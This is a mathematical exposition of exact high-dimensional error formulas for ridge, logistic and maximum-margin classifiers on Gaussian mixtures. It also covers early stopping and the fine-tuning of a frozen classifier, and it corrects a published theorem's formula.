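A smaller penalty cannot reduce the error here because averaging is already Bayes-optimal. The noise is the same in every direction, so any covariance correction estimated from data can only add error. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*. Their exact error curves for least squares peak at n = p when the penalty is 10⁻⁷, and with a tuned penalty the error equals the Bayes-optimal error.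 Simulations with 1000 features matched these results.

The best penalty for classification is larger than the best one for squared loss. A very large γ shrinks w towards zero, so every score is close to 0 and the squared loss is close to 1, but the signs of the scores are as accurate as they can be. At ‖μ‖ = 2 and p/n = 0.5, squared loss is lowest at γ ≈ 0.7, where the classification error is 4.0%. Averaging, which is the limit of large γ, has an error of 3.0%. Tuning the penalty by squared loss on held-out data therefore gives too small a value for classification.

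The rule fails when the classes differ in size, because the classifier then needs an intercept. Least squares normally leaves the intercept unpenalised, so under a very large penalty the weights shrink to almost zero, the intercept stays near the average label, and the classifier assigns every point to the larger class. Mignacco and colleagues found that with 20% of the data in one class, least squares does not reach the Bayes-optimal error at any penalty strength. Averaging with a separately tuned intercept does reach it.

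Discriminant analysis, which computes its intercept from the two estimated class means, has a milder version of the problem. Wang and Jiang show that it makes more mistakes on the class with fewer training examples, because that class's estimated mean is noisier. They also show that noise in the covariance estimate amplifies this bias, and they derive a constant that removes the bias when added to the intercept.

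### When the noise differs between directions

If the noise covariance Σ has unequal eigenvalues, the ideal weight vector is Σ⁻¹μ, which puts more weight on directions with little noise. Averaging estimates μ instead, which is the wrong vector however much data there is. Least squares estimates Σ⁻¹μ, but it relies on a noisy estimate of Σ.

Dobriban and Wager give exact formulas for both, on the assumption that μ has random coordinates and so favours no direction. Let A₋₁, A₁ and A₂ be the averages of 1/v, v and v² over the eigenvalues v of Σ. The accuracies are

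least squares, p < n: Φ( √(1 − η) · ‖μ‖²A₋₁ / √(‖μ‖²A₋₁ + η) )

averaging: Φ( ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖²A₁ + ηA₂) )

Suppose ‖μ‖ = 1 and p/n = 0.5. We can compare noise that has variance 1 in every direction with noise that has variance 0.1 in half the directions and 1.9 in the other half. The average variance is 1 in both cases.

| Test error | Equal noise | Variances 0.1 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 15.9% | 1.1% |
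| Averaging (γ → ∞) | 20.7% | 23.4% |
| Least squares (γ → 0) | 28.2% | 6.1% |
| Ridge with the best penalty | 20.7% | 4.1% |

With unequal noise the best penalty is about 0.05, and averaging makes nearly six times as many errors as the best ridge classifier. Dobriban and Wager prove that, for a given average variance and signal strength, equal noise is the worst case for least squares. The isotropic mixture is therefore the model in which estimating a covariance looks least useful, and an unlimited penalty, which is best in that model, should not be assumed best for real features without checking their covariance.

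The error can also depend on the direction of the signal, which is the difference between the class means. Wang and Jiang consider 200 examples with 100 features, where the correlation between two features halves with each step of distance between them. They place the signal along a single eigenvector of Σ and keep the best possible error at 10%. In the limit, least squares has an error of 21% whichever eigenvector they use. Averaging has an error of 10.6% if the signal lies along the noisiest direction and 29% if it lies along the quietest, where noise from the other directions swamps it.

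No single summary of Σ captures these effects. Dobriban and Wager compare two covariance structures with similar condition numbers (the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest) and the same best possible error of 1%. One has exponentially distributed eigenvalues, and the other comes from a model of populations related by an evolutionary tree. Regularised discriminant analysis has a much higher error on the exponential one. They also find that the best penalty increases with signal strength in a strongly correlated model, whereas in the isotropic model it is infinite at every signal strength.

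In practice Σ and μ are unknown, and so is the best penalty. *A Large Dimensional Study of Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (Elkhalil, Kammoun and colleagues, 2017) derives an estimate of the test error that uses only the training data and converges to the true error, so a one-dimensional search over γ can replace cross-validation. The paper's error formula also allows each class to have its own covariance. Linear discriminant analysis does not seem to exploit a difference between the two covariances. Quadratic discriminant analysis is designed to exploit it, but the class means contribute only if the squared distance between them grows at least as fast as √p.

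Ridge is only one way to regularise a covariance matrix. Lolas (2020), in *Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory*, studies regularisers that apply any function to the sample eigenvalues. In regression with random coefficients, none of them beats a well-tuned ridge penalty. Ridge doesn't have this guarantee in classification, where Lolas finds that combining it with an established nonlinear correction of the eigenvalues comes close to the optimum.

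### Who derived these formulas

Statisticians first studied discriminant analysis, which substitutes estimates of the class means and covariance into the ideal rule. When the classes are balanced and have the same covariance, regularised discriminant analysis has the same weight direction as a ridge classifier, apart from a difference that vanishes in the limit, so the formulas for one method also apply to the other.

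Sitgreaves published an exact error formula for the unregularised method in 1961, but Dičiūnas and Raudys describe it as very complicated to calculate. Raudys's 1967 result for averaging was the first simple asymptotic formula. Deev in 1970 and Raudys in 1972 added the factor √(1 − η) for an estimated covariance. *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers* states the result as two correction terms, one for the inexact means and one for the inexact covariance, as in the ridge formula. Raudys and Young (2004), in *Results in statistical discriminant analysis*, report that most of this Soviet work was unknown to Western statisticians.

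Serdobolskii analysed regularised discriminant analysis in 1983 for a class of estimators that includes ridge. According to Dobriban and Wager, those results cover only p below n and are sometimes hard to evaluate numerically. Zollanvari and Dougherty published estimators of the regularised method's error in 2015. In the same year, Dobriban and Wager gave explicit limits for the error at every ratio p/n, assuming random class means. The test formula above is the identity-covariance case of their result. Wang and Jiang removed the assumption of random means in 2017.

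A second line of work, from machine learning, studies the least-squares support vector machine, which fits labels of +1 and −1 by penalised least squares after a nonlinear transformation of the data. Without the transformation, it is a ridge classifier with an intercept. Tiomoko, Couillet and Tiomoko Ali (2020) point out in *Large Dimensional Analysis and Improvement of Multi Task Learning* that the regression and classification versions of the squared loss give the same classifier when the labels are ±1. *Random matrices meet machine learning* (2016) contains the first random-matrix analysis of the least-squares support vector machine on a Gaussian mixture. Liao and Couillet (2017) give the full analysis in *A Large Dimensional Analysis of Least Squares Support Vector Machines*, and find that the score of a new point is asymptotically Gaussian with an explicit mean and variance.

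Their penalty is large relative to the random part of the kernel matrix, which holds the similarities between training examples, so the factor h does not appear. For two opposite centres with identity covariance, their formula reduces to the one for averaging for any kernel whose similarity decreases with distance. In this scaling, a nonlinear kernel does no better than averaging, as expected when the ideal boundary is flat.

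Fine-tuning researchers use the ridge formula as a baseline. El Firdoussi compares every fine-tuned classifier with a ridge classifier trained on the target data alone. In the illustration with 40 target examples and γ = 0.1, the formulas give this baseline a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 54.9%, almost the same as for averaging.

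## Do other losses change the answer?

The formulas for ridge classifiers rely on the squared loss, which makes the best weight vector the solution of a linear system. Many practitioners instead use logistic regression or support vector machines, whose weights have no closed-form formula. Their errors in the proportional regime can still be computed by solving a small system of equations. On the two-class mixture, the choice of loss affects the error a great deal when the penalty is small, but none of these alternatives beats a well-tuned ridge classifier.

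### From n weights to three numbers

All three methods choose w to minimise

(1/n) Σ ℓ(w·sᵢ) + (γ/2)‖w‖²

where sᵢ = yᵢxᵢ is a signed point and t = w·sᵢ is its score. They differ only in the loss ℓ.

| Loss | ℓ(t) | c = −ℓ′(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared (ridge) | (1 − t)²/2 | 1 − t |
| Logistic | log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | 1/(1 + eᵗ) |
| Hinge (support vector machine) | max(0, 1 − t) | 1 if t < 1, 0 if t > 1 |

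Setting the gradient to zero gives γw = (1/n) Σ cᵢsᵢ, so every such classifier is a weighted average of the signed points. The weight cᵢ depends on example i's score, and therefore on w. The equation is linear in w only for the squared loss.

Leaving one example out again gets around the problem. Putting example i back into the training set pulls its score from gᵢ, the score it gets when left out, up to the value t that solves

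t + δℓ′(t) = gᵢ

For the squared loss, t = (gᵢ + δ)/(1 + δ), the relation we found for ridge. For other losses, t is not a linear function of gᵢ, and δ takes a different value.

As before, a fresh score g is Gaussian with mean M and variance V. Write t(g) for the solution of the equation above and c(g) = −ℓ′(t(g)) for the resulting weight. Mai and Liao (2019), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, derive a system of this kind for any smooth convex loss. With identity covariance, it reduces to three equations for M, V and δ:

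M = (δ/η) ‖μ‖² E[c]

V = (δ/η)² ( ‖μ‖² E[c]² + η E[c²] )

η/δ = γ + E[ ℓ″(t) / (1 + δℓ″(t)) ]

The averages are over the Gaussian score g. M is the signal in the classifier's score, V is the noise, and δ measures how strongly an example affects its own training score. We can solve the system numerically by guessing M, V and δ, computing the averages, and updating the guesses until they stop changing. For the squared loss, the solution is the ridge formula.

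Dividing M by √V cancels δ/η and leaves

test accuracy = Φ( ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + ηR) ), where R = E[c²]/E[c]²

This is the accuracy formula for averaging, with the noise term η multiplied by R. Since the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean, R is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if every example has the same weight. So on this mixture, other losses can have higher error than averaging but not lower.

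The same numbers give the training accuracy. A training score is positive when g exceeds δℓ′(0), so for logistic regression the training accuracy is Φ((M + δ/2)/√V). Mai and Liao simulated logistic regression on 900 examples with 300 features, and the test error was almost identical to the predicted one.

### Four routes to the same equations

The leave-one-out argument extends the resolvent calculation of the earlier sections. It removes one example or one feature at a time and shows that the solution barely changes. As with ridge, subtracting δcᵢ from a training score recovers gᵢ, so we can estimate the test error without held-out data. Mai and Liao's proof requires a loss with three continuous derivatives, which excludes the hinge loss, although they note that smooth losses can approximate it.

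The second route is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem. Any convex loss can be written as a maximum over an extra variable, ℓ(t) = max over u of (ut − ℓ̃(u)), where ℓ̃ is another convex function. Training then becomes a minimisation over w and a maximisation over n such variables, collected in a vector u. The n × p noise matrix Z appears only in the product u·Zw. An inequality that Gordon proved in 1985 lets us compare this problem with one where

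‖w‖ s·u + ‖u‖ g·w

replaces u·Zw, and s and g are vectors of independent Gaussian numbers. The new problem has n + p random numbers instead of np, and it splits into separate problems for each example. Gordon's inequality bounds the training loss from one side, and convexity supplies the other. Mignacco and colleagues used this route for any convex loss with a ridge penalty, an intercept and classes of unequal size. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2021), in *Sharp Guarantees and Optimal Performance for Inference in Binary and Gaussian-Mixture Models*, used it for unpenalised losses. It handles the hinge loss directly, but Gordon's inequality requires Gaussian noise.

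Approximate message passing is an iterative algorithm whose iterates are designed to have a known Gaussian distribution at every step. A short recursion, called state evolution, gives the parameters of that distribution. To study a classifier, researchers construct a version of the algorithm whose fixed point satisfies the classifier's gradient condition, and the recursion's fixed point then gives the equations. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues, 2021) uses this method because it considers several classes with different covariances. The weights then form a matrix whose rows cannot be treated separately, and existing min-max arguments did not cover that case.

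The replica method from statistical physics is the oldest of the four and the only one not rigorous. It treats the training loss as the energy of a physical system. To average a logarithm over random datasets, it instead averages whole-number powers of the quantity inside the logarithm and then lets the power go to zero, a step with no general justification. Physicists applied it to a closely related model around 1990. Mignacco and colleagues proved that its equations are correct for two classes, and Loureiro and colleagues did the same for many classes.

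### When logistic regression has no solution

A dataset is linearly separable if some w gives every training example a positive score. Doubling such a w doubles every score and lowers every logistic loss. Without a penalty, the loss therefore keeps falling towards zero as w grows, and no finite w minimises it.

In the proportional regime, this happens above a sharp threshold in p/n. Taheri and colleagues state a condition that we can rewrite as follows. The training data are separable, with probability tending to one, if

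p/n > min over c of E[ min(0, c‖μ‖ + Z)² ] / (1 − c²)

where Z is a standard Gaussian number and c, in this formula, is the cosine of the angle between w and μ. A unit vector w at this angle gives scores distributed as c‖μ‖ + Z, and the numerator is the average squared shortfall of the negative ones. The part of w perpendicular to μ can be adjusted to the training noise to remove these shortfalls, and its capacity to do so is proportional to (p/n)(1 − c²).

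With no signal, the training set stops being linearly separable at a threshold of p/n = 1/2, or two examples per feature, which Cover found in 1965 for random labels. The threshold rises to about 3.7 examples per feature with ‖μ‖ = 1 and about 21 with ‖μ‖ = 2. In the earlier illustration, where the signal strength is 0.8, it is about 3, so the 5000 source examples are not separable, but the 40 target examples are.

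Separable data are common in practice. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train logistic classifiers on the internal activations of language models to detect concepts, and report that these activations are often nearly separable. When the data are separable, any positive ridge penalty restores a finite solution. Tuning the penalty on validation data raised accuracy at each model's best layer by an average of 3.1 percentage points over a fixed penalty.

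As the penalty goes to zero on separable data, logistic regression and the support vector machine converge to the same classifier, the one with the largest margin (the smallest score of any training example when w has length 1). To find its error, we change the separability condition to require scores above k instead of zero, which replaces min(0, c‖μ‖ + Z) with min(0, c‖μ‖ + Z − k). The largest achievable k determines c, and the test error is Φ(−c‖μ‖). The table compares the results for ‖μ‖ = 2 with the two ridge limits from the previous section, all at ratios above the separability threshold.

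| p/n | Least squares, γ → 0 | Maximum margin | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 8.2% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 7.0% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 5.1% | 2.4% |

The maximum-margin classifier's error has no peak at p = n, because the classifier doesn't change abruptly when the covariance matrix becomes invertible. Least squares has lower error once there are enough examples per feature. Mignacco and colleagues found that logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin limit very slowly as the penalty shrinks, so with the small penalties used in practice its error can differ from the values in the middle column.

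### What a large penalty does

Averaging has the lowest error in every row, and each of these classifiers approaches averaging as the penalty γ grows. The weight vector w shrinks, so every score approaches zero, every weight cᵢ approaches the same number, −ℓ′(0), and R tends to 1. Mignacco and colleagues prove that with equally large classes, any loss with a finite second derivative at zero reaches the Bayes-optimal error in this limit. In their calculations, the error curves of the squared, logistic and hinge losses became smooth and approached the optimum as the penalty increased.

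As with ridge, a very large penalty fails if the classifier has an unpenalised intercept and the classes differ even slightly in size. Mignacco and colleagues computed the error of least squares with the smaller class making up 40%, 49%, 49.9% and so on of the data. The range of penalties that work well widens as the classes become more equal, but it has no upper limit only at exactly 50%. The penalty still has to be tuned, because a finite sample almost never has exactly equal classes, and even simulations with equal class probabilities and 10,000 features fell to chance level when the penalty was large enough.

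Loureiro and colleagues extend the theory to any fixed number K of classes, each with its own mean and covariance, and to any convex loss or penalty that meets some technical conditions. The scalars become K × K matrices, because each class now has a score for every label, but their size does not grow with p. The equations assume that a unique fixed point exists. Their main findings agree with the two-class case:

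- With cross-entropy, the multi-class version of the logistic loss, there is again a sharp separability transition. Below a critical number of examples per feature, training error is zero and the unpenalised problem has no solution. The critical number rises with K, since each class then has fewer examples, and falls as the noise increases.
- With three equally large classes and the same round noise in each, the error approaches the Bayes-optimal error as the ridge penalty grows.
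- With two equally large classes whose noise variances are 0.1 and 0.01, the best penalty is finite and depends on the number of examples per feature.

Changing the penalty can help more than changing the loss. In one example where only 10% of the features carry signal, an ℓ₁ penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, has a much lower error than ridge if the informative features are no noisier than the rest. If they are noisier, the two penalties have about the same error.

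### Why the squared loss is hard to beat

Mai and Liao prove that the squared loss is still the best choice when the noise has a general covariance C, even though averaging is no longer the right target. The argument is short when there is no penalty and n exceeds p. In that case, every classifier points towards C⁻¹μ on average, and the formula above gives its accuracy with μ·C⁻¹μ in place of ‖μ‖². The loss affects accuracy only through R, which measures how unequal the weights cᵢ are.

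Without a penalty, the gradient condition is Σ cᵢsᵢ = 0, which puts p linear constraints on the n weights. Among weights that meet these constraints, the projection of (1, …, 1) onto the allowed subspace gives the smallest R. The least-squares weights, cᵢ = 1 − w·sᵢ, are this projection. The same argument shows that no linear combination of unpenalised classifiers trained with different losses can beat least squares.

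With many examples per feature and ‖μ‖ = 2, R tends to 5 for least squares and about 14.6 for logistic regression, so logistic regression needs nearly three times as many examples to reach the same accuracy. At ‖μ‖ = 2, most points have scores around 8 and logistic weights close to zero, so a few points near the boundary determine w. At ‖μ‖ = 1, the two values of R are 2 and 2.2, so the choice of loss hardly matters.

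Mai and Liao compare ridge-penalized losses at equal bias rather than equal γ, because the same γ biases the direction of w by different amounts under different losses. At equal bias, error is lowest when c(g) is a straight line, as it is for the squared loss. The squared loss can also reach every level of bias that any other loss can, so with its best penalty it does at least as well as any other loss with its own best penalty, at every ratio p/n. With identity covariance, all the losses tie because they all reach averaging.

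These results assume a smooth convex loss and Gaussian mixture data with equally likely classes centred at ±μ and the same covariance in both. Taheri and colleagues, who independently proved the unpenalised result for identity covariance, also study data where the features form a single Gaussian cloud and the label is a noisy function of them. Least squares is optimal when the feature along the signal direction, multiplied by the label, is Gaussian. This holds exactly in the mixture, but in the single-cloud model it holds only approximately, when the signal is weak. When the labels follow a logistic model with signal strength 1, the least-squares weight vector achieves at least 99.7% of the best possible correlation with the true one. *Fundamental Limits of Ridge-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization in High Dimensions* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) shows that tuned ridge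 is also close to optimal in this model, but that the gap grows sharply with signal strength. Least squares can also be suboptimal in a mixture with non-Gaussian noise.

### Stopping before the data are fitted

Stopping gradient descent early is another way to avoid the maximum-margin solution. If we start at w = 0, every score is zero and every example has the same weight, so the first step gives the averaging classifier (the last column of the table above). If the data are separable and we keep training on the logistic loss, ‖w‖ grows without limit and the direction of w approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier (the middle column). On a mixture with identity covariance, it is best to stop after the first step.

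When the noise differs between directions, it is better to train for longer, but to stop before the model fits the training data perfectly. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies this case with a fixed share of labels flipped at random. In its simulation with 972 examples, 3888 features and 10% of labels flipped, the test error falls and then rises as training approaches a perfect fit.

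They stop when ‖w‖ first reaches four times the length of the ideal weight vector Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the noise covariance. They prove an upper bound on the excess error (the error above the best possible) at that time, and a lower bound for every method that learns from n examples. The bounds match, up to constants, when the eigenvalues of Σ decay fast enough. The excess error shrinks like n^(−2/3) if the i-th eigenvalue falls like 1/i², and like (log n)/n if the eigenvalues fall exponentially. No method can improve on these rates for every μ.

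A third theorem covers every linear classifier that fits all the training labels, including the maximum-margin one. When p grows like n log n, the excess error of such a classifier is at least of order 1/log n, even if no labels are flipped. Increasing n from a thousand to a million halves this lower bound but divides the n^(−2/3) rate for early stopping by 100.

These theorems give rates with unspecified constants, so they don't predict the error at a given n and p as the proportional formulas do. The stopping time also depends on Σ and μ, which are unknown in practice. Buna and colleagues describe this as an existence result and leave open how to use the data to choose a stopping time with the same guarantee.

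## What is the exact test error after fine-tuning?

In the running example, with 1000 features and 40 target examples, training on the target data alone gives about 55% accuracy. The test error also has an exact formula when training starts from a pre-trained classifier. Deriving it requires only one more vector than the derivation for ridge.

### The fine-tuning model

El Firdoussi and colleagues published the model in October 2025. The source data follow the two-class mixture with mean μ, and a ridge classifier trained on N source examples gives a weight vector w̃, which then stays frozen. The target data follow a mixture with a different mean,

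xᵢ = yᵢμ_β + zᵢ, where μ_β = βμ + μ⊥

and μ⊥ is perpendicular to μ. If β = 0, the tasks have nothing in common. If β = 1 and μ⊥ = 0, they are the same task.

Fine-tuning multiplies the frozen vector by a number α, the base scale, and trains an adapter v on the n target examples by minimising

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − (αw̃ + v)·xᵢ)² + γ‖v‖²

The fine-tuned classifier is w = αw̃ + v. Ordinary adapter methods correspond to α = 1, and α = 0 means training on the target data alone. LoRA would also limit the rank of the adapter, but this has no effect here because the classifier is a single weight vector.

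Since v = w − αw̃, we can write the same problem in terms of w:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + γ‖w − αw̃‖²

This is ridge regression with a different centre. The usual penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and this one pulls them towards αw̃. Setting the gradient to zero gives

w = Q(s̄ + αγw̃)

where Q = (S + γI)⁻¹ is the resolvent of the target data and s̄ is the average of the signed target points. With α = 0 this is the ridge classifier Qs̄.

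The matrix γQ determines how much of the old classifier remains after fine-tuning. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue ν, the fine-tuned classifier keeps a share γ/(ν + γ) of αw̃. In the illustration, it keeps all of αw̃ along the 960 eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero and, at γ = 0.1, less than 1% along the other 40. Averaged over all the eigenvectors, the share is γm, or 0.96.

### The formula for any frozen vector

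The derivation does not depend on how someone obtained w̃, provided that it is independent of the target data. Only three numbers matter:

a = ‖μ_β‖², b = ‖w̃‖² and c = w̃·μ_β

The alignment ρ = c/√(ab) is the cosine of the angle between the frozen vector and the target mean. We also need m, δ and h for the target ratio η and penalty γ, and λ = a + 1 + γ(1 + δ), which is the same as for a ridge classifier on the target data.

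As before, write S = S_c + s̄s̄ᵀ, where the centred covariance S_c is independent of s̄, and let Q_c = (S_c + γI)⁻¹. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives

Qs̄ = Q_c s̄ / (1 + D)

Qw̃ = Q_c w̃ − Q_c s̄ · (s̄·Q_c w̃) / (1 + D)

with D = s̄·Q_c s̄. Both random numbers in these expressions have limits. The inner product s̄·Q_c w̃ tends to mc, because the noise in s̄ is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector. The sum 1 + D tends to 1 + δ + ma, which equals mλ. Substituting these into w = Qs̄ + αγQw̃ and collecting terms gives

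w ≈ Q_c [ (1 − αγmc)/(mλ) · s̄ + αγw̃ ]

Only the direction of w affects accuracy, so we can divide by the coefficient of s̄ as long as it is positive. The classifier then points along Q_c(s̄ + κw̃), where

κ = αγmλ / (1 − αγmc)

is the source weight. It measures how much the pre-trained vector counts relative to the target data's own estimate of the mean.

The matrix Q_c is independent of both s̄ and w̃, so it acts on their sum as it would on any fixed vector. The inner product of Q_c(s̄ + κw̃) with μ_β tends to m(a + κc), and its squared length tends to m²/h times ‖s̄ + κw̃‖², which tends to a + η + 2κc + κ²b. Therefore

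test accuracy = Φ( √h (a + κc) / √(a + η + 2κc + κ²b) )

With κ = 0 this is the ridge formula.

El Firdoussi proves an equivalent result for an arbitrary frozen vector in Theorem 4.5 of the thesis and in the paper's appendix. The theorem gives the mean and second moment of the classifier's score as polynomials in α with long coefficients. The formula above rearranges these so that α and γ enter only through κ and h, and expanding it reproduces the theorem's mean and variance term by term.

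The rearrangement also gives a better way to interpret α. The ratio α/(1 + α), which El Firdoussi and colleagues suggest interpreting as the source task's percentage contribution, does not measure the source's share of the final classifier, because the adapter also changes with α. For ordinary fine-tuning, the ratio is 50%. But with a well-aligned source in the illustration (β = 0.9), ordinary fine-tuning gives κ = 29, κc = 4.4 and a = 0.64, so the source supplies 87% of the average score on a new target example.

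Training scores relate to fresh scores as they do for ridge, because the frozen term enters an example's training score and its left-out score in the same way. With 40 examples, δ is so large that training accuracy is 100% at any moderate α, whether or not fine-tuning worked.

### The best source weight

Setting the derivative of the accuracy with respect to κ to zero gives

c(a + η + 2κc + κ²b) = (a + κc)(c + κb)

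Most terms cancel, leaving

κ* = ηc / (ab − c²)

The best weight κ* is proportional to η, so it grows as target examples become scarcer. It also grows with the alignment c. If c is negative, the frozen vector points away from the target mean and κ* is negative, so the best classifier uses the frozen vector with its sign reversed. If c = 0, the best classifier ignores the source.

Solving the definition of κ for α turns this into the best base scale:

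α* = η(1 + γ(1 + δ))c / ( γ(1 + δ) (λab − (λ − η)c²) )

This is the formula in El Firdoussi's Theorem 4.6. It is harder to read than κ* because it also corrects for the penalty and the length of the frozen vector w̃. Doubling w̃ halves α*, so the product α*w̃ depends only on the direction of w̃.

The accuracy at the best weight has a simple geometric form. Let θ be the angle between s̄ + κ*w̃ and μ_β. Then

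cot²θ = a/η + ρ²/(1 − ρ²) and best accuracy = Φ( √h ‖μ_β‖ cos θ )

The first term is the squared cotangent of the angle between s̄ and μ_β, and the second is the same quantity for w̃. They add because the errors of the two vectors are independent, and so nearly perpendicular in high dimension. The best combination of the two therefore points closer to the target mean than either vector alone, unless the source is useless. The resolvent then turns this combination away from the target mean by an angle whose cosine is √h, which can cancel the gain.

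### When the source is a ridge classifier

If w̃ comes from ridge regression on the source data, we already have b and c from the ridge formulas. The average score of a ridge classifier on its own task is ‖μ‖²/λ̃, where λ̃ = ‖μ‖² + 1 + γ̃(1 + δ̃) and a tilde marks the source version of each quantity. The variance of that score is the squared length of w̃. So

c = β‖μ‖²/λ̃ and b = (‖μ‖² + η̃)/(h̃λ̃²)

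The part μ⊥ does not appear in c because w̃ has no systematic component along it.

In the illustration, both means have length 0.8, so β is the cosine of the angle between them. With a source penalty of γ̃ = 2, the source classifier is 75.5% accurate on its own task and has length 0.245. The formulas give these target accuracies:

| β | Alignment ρ | Target data only (α = 0) | Ordinary fine-tuning (α = 1) | Best α | Accuracy at best α |
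|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 54.9% | 57.2% | 0.89 | 57.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 54.9% | 63.1% | 2.24 | 63.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 54.9% | 70.5% | 4.08 | 73.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from using the source at all. Choosing α well adds 2.5 points at β = 0.9 and almost nothing at β = 0.2. The best α exceeds 1 in the last two rows largely because the ridge penalty has shrunk w̃, whose average score on a source example is 0.17, whereas the labels are ±1.

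At β = 0.9, the source classifier without fine-tuning has 73.3% accuracy, slightly more than the best fine-tuned classifier. The source classifier's angle to the target mean is 39.0 degrees. Adding the target data at the best weight reduces the angle to 38.7 degrees, but the resolvent increases it to 40.1 degrees.

El Firdoussi and colleagues also state a theorem for this special case, and its printed formula contains an error. The coefficient of α² in the second moment, which they call T₃, should contain b. The printed version has

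(‖μ‖²/λ̃²) · (1 + (1 − h̃)(1 − 2‖μ‖²/λ̃))

in its place. If μ = 0, the source data contain no classes, and this expression is zero. But w̃ is then pure noise with squared length η̃/(h̃λ̃²), and adding pure noise to a classifier must increase the variance of its score.

The omission comes from the last steps of the proof. One step drops a matrix because its effect in any single direction is of order 1/N, but the sum of these effects over p directions does not vanish. The next step leaves out the factor 1/h̃ when evaluating a trace. Finally, the proof moves the noise term inside a bracket, which wrongly multiplies it by ‖μ‖²/λ̃². The version of the theorem in the appendix places the bracket correctly but still has the other two errors. The theorem for an arbitrary w̃ is correct, and substituting the b above into it gives the right answer for a ridge source.

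In the illustration, the printed expression gives 0.045, while the true b is 0.060. With the smaller value, the source classifier's predicted accuracy on its own task is 78.7%, almost the best possible 78.8%, and the predicted accuracy of fine-tuning at β = 0.9 is 75.8% at α = 5.4. The true accuracy at that α is 72.9%, which is still within 0.1 points of the best over α, so the mistake affects the predicted accuracy much more than the choice of α. The paper's simulated score distributions would not have revealed the mistake, because they use 5000 source examples, 400 features and a source signal strength of 1.5, where the printed expression makes w̃ less than 3% too short.

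### Scaling the old weights or changing the penalty

The main conclusion that El Firdoussi and colleagues draw is that the best α is generally not 1. The formula supports this for a fixed penalty, but it also shows that α* depends on γ as well as on how related the tasks are. The best source weight κ* does not involve γ at all, whereas the α that produces it does. This is the case β = 0.9 again, with different penalties:

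| γ | Best α | Accuracy at α = 1 | Accuracy at best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.08 | 70.5% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 3.48 | 71.8% | 73.2% |
| 100 | 1.53 | 73.3% | 73.4% |
| 1000 | 0.24 | 73.3% | 73.4% |

A larger penalty shrinks the adapter, which carries the information from the target data, so the best scale α for the frozen weights is also smaller. At γ ≈ 187 the best α is exactly 1, and ordinary fine-tuning with that penalty reaches 73.4%. This is better than the best rescaling at γ = 0.1 because the larger penalty also increases h, as it did for ridge classifiers.

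So in this model, tuning the penalty can often replace tuning α, but not when the alignment is weak and p exceeds n. In that case, κ at α = 1 has a positive lower limit, however small the penalty. In the illustration, the best κ for unrelated tasks (β = 0) is zero, but ordinary fine-tuning cannot bring κ below 24.6. Ordinary fine-tuning is about 53% accurate, compared with 55% for training on the target data alone.

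This conclusion assumes that the noise has equal variance in every direction. With unequal noise, the best ridge penalty is finite, and α and γ would probably have separate effects, with γ setting the strength of the covariance correction and α the weight of the source.

### Scales that are too large or negative

The denominator of κ, 1 − αγmc, reaches zero at a finite α when c is positive (α = 6.8 for β = 0.9). The average score of αw̃ on a target example is αc, and least squares fits the scores to 1. Once αγmc exceeds 1, the frozen weights' scores are too high, and the adapter subtracts part of s̄ to lower them. κ is then negative, the classifier points along −(s̄ + κw̃), and the accuracy formula needs a minus sign in front of its argument.

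Making α too large lowers accuracy only slightly here, because the classifier approaches Qw̃ as α grows and the source is good. Accuracy falls from 73.0% at the best α to 72.8% at α = 10, and tends to 72.5% as α → ∞.

Negative scales are much worse. El Firdoussi and colleagues give the value

ᾱ = −a / (γ(1 + δ)c)

as the unique minimiser of the test accuracy, on the grounds that the worst possible accuracy is 50%. But 50% is the accuracy of guessing, and a classifier that points away from the target mean does worse than guessing. At ᾱ the average score is zero and the accuracy is exactly 50%. For β = 0.9, ᾱ is −0.17. At α = −1 the accuracy is 35%, and it keeps falling towards 27.5% as α goes to minus infinity. No finite α gives the lowest accuracy.

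A harmful source can push accuracy below 50% even at α = 1, which is ordinary fine-tuning, whereas a helpful source does so only at negative values of α that nobody would choose. If β = −0.5, the 50% point is ᾱ = 0.31, so ordinary fine-tuning is past it. Its accuracy is 43%, compared with 55% from training on the target data alone.

### Fine-tuning without a penalty

El Firdoussi and colleagues say that the penalty is essential because, as γ goes to zero, the fine-tuned classifier becomes the ordinary least-squares solution and no longer depends on α or w̃. This is true when n is at least p. S then has no zero eigenvalues, so γQ tends to the zero matrix and the old classifier's contribution vanishes.

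When p exceeds n, as is usual in fine-tuning, S has p − n zero eigenvalues, and γQ equals 1 in those directions for every γ. As the penalty vanishes, γQ tends to the projection onto the directions perpendicular to all n training examples, so the part of αw̃ in these directions is kept in full. The fine-tuned weight vector tends to the one closest to αw̃ among those that fit every target label exactly. In the illustration, 96% of the squared length of w̃ is kept, and at β = 0.9 ordinary fine-tuning with a vanishing penalty is 70.4% accurate, almost the same as with γ = 0.1.

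Gradient descent reaches the same solution without any penalty. Each step on the squared loss adds a combination of the training examples to the weights, so the weights' component perpendicular to those examples never changes. Starting from αw̃, gradient descent therefore ends at the exact fit closest to αw̃. *Universality in Transfer Learning for Linear Models* (Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi) defines fine-tuning as finding this fit, and cites earlier work for the proof that stochastic gradient descent also reaches it.

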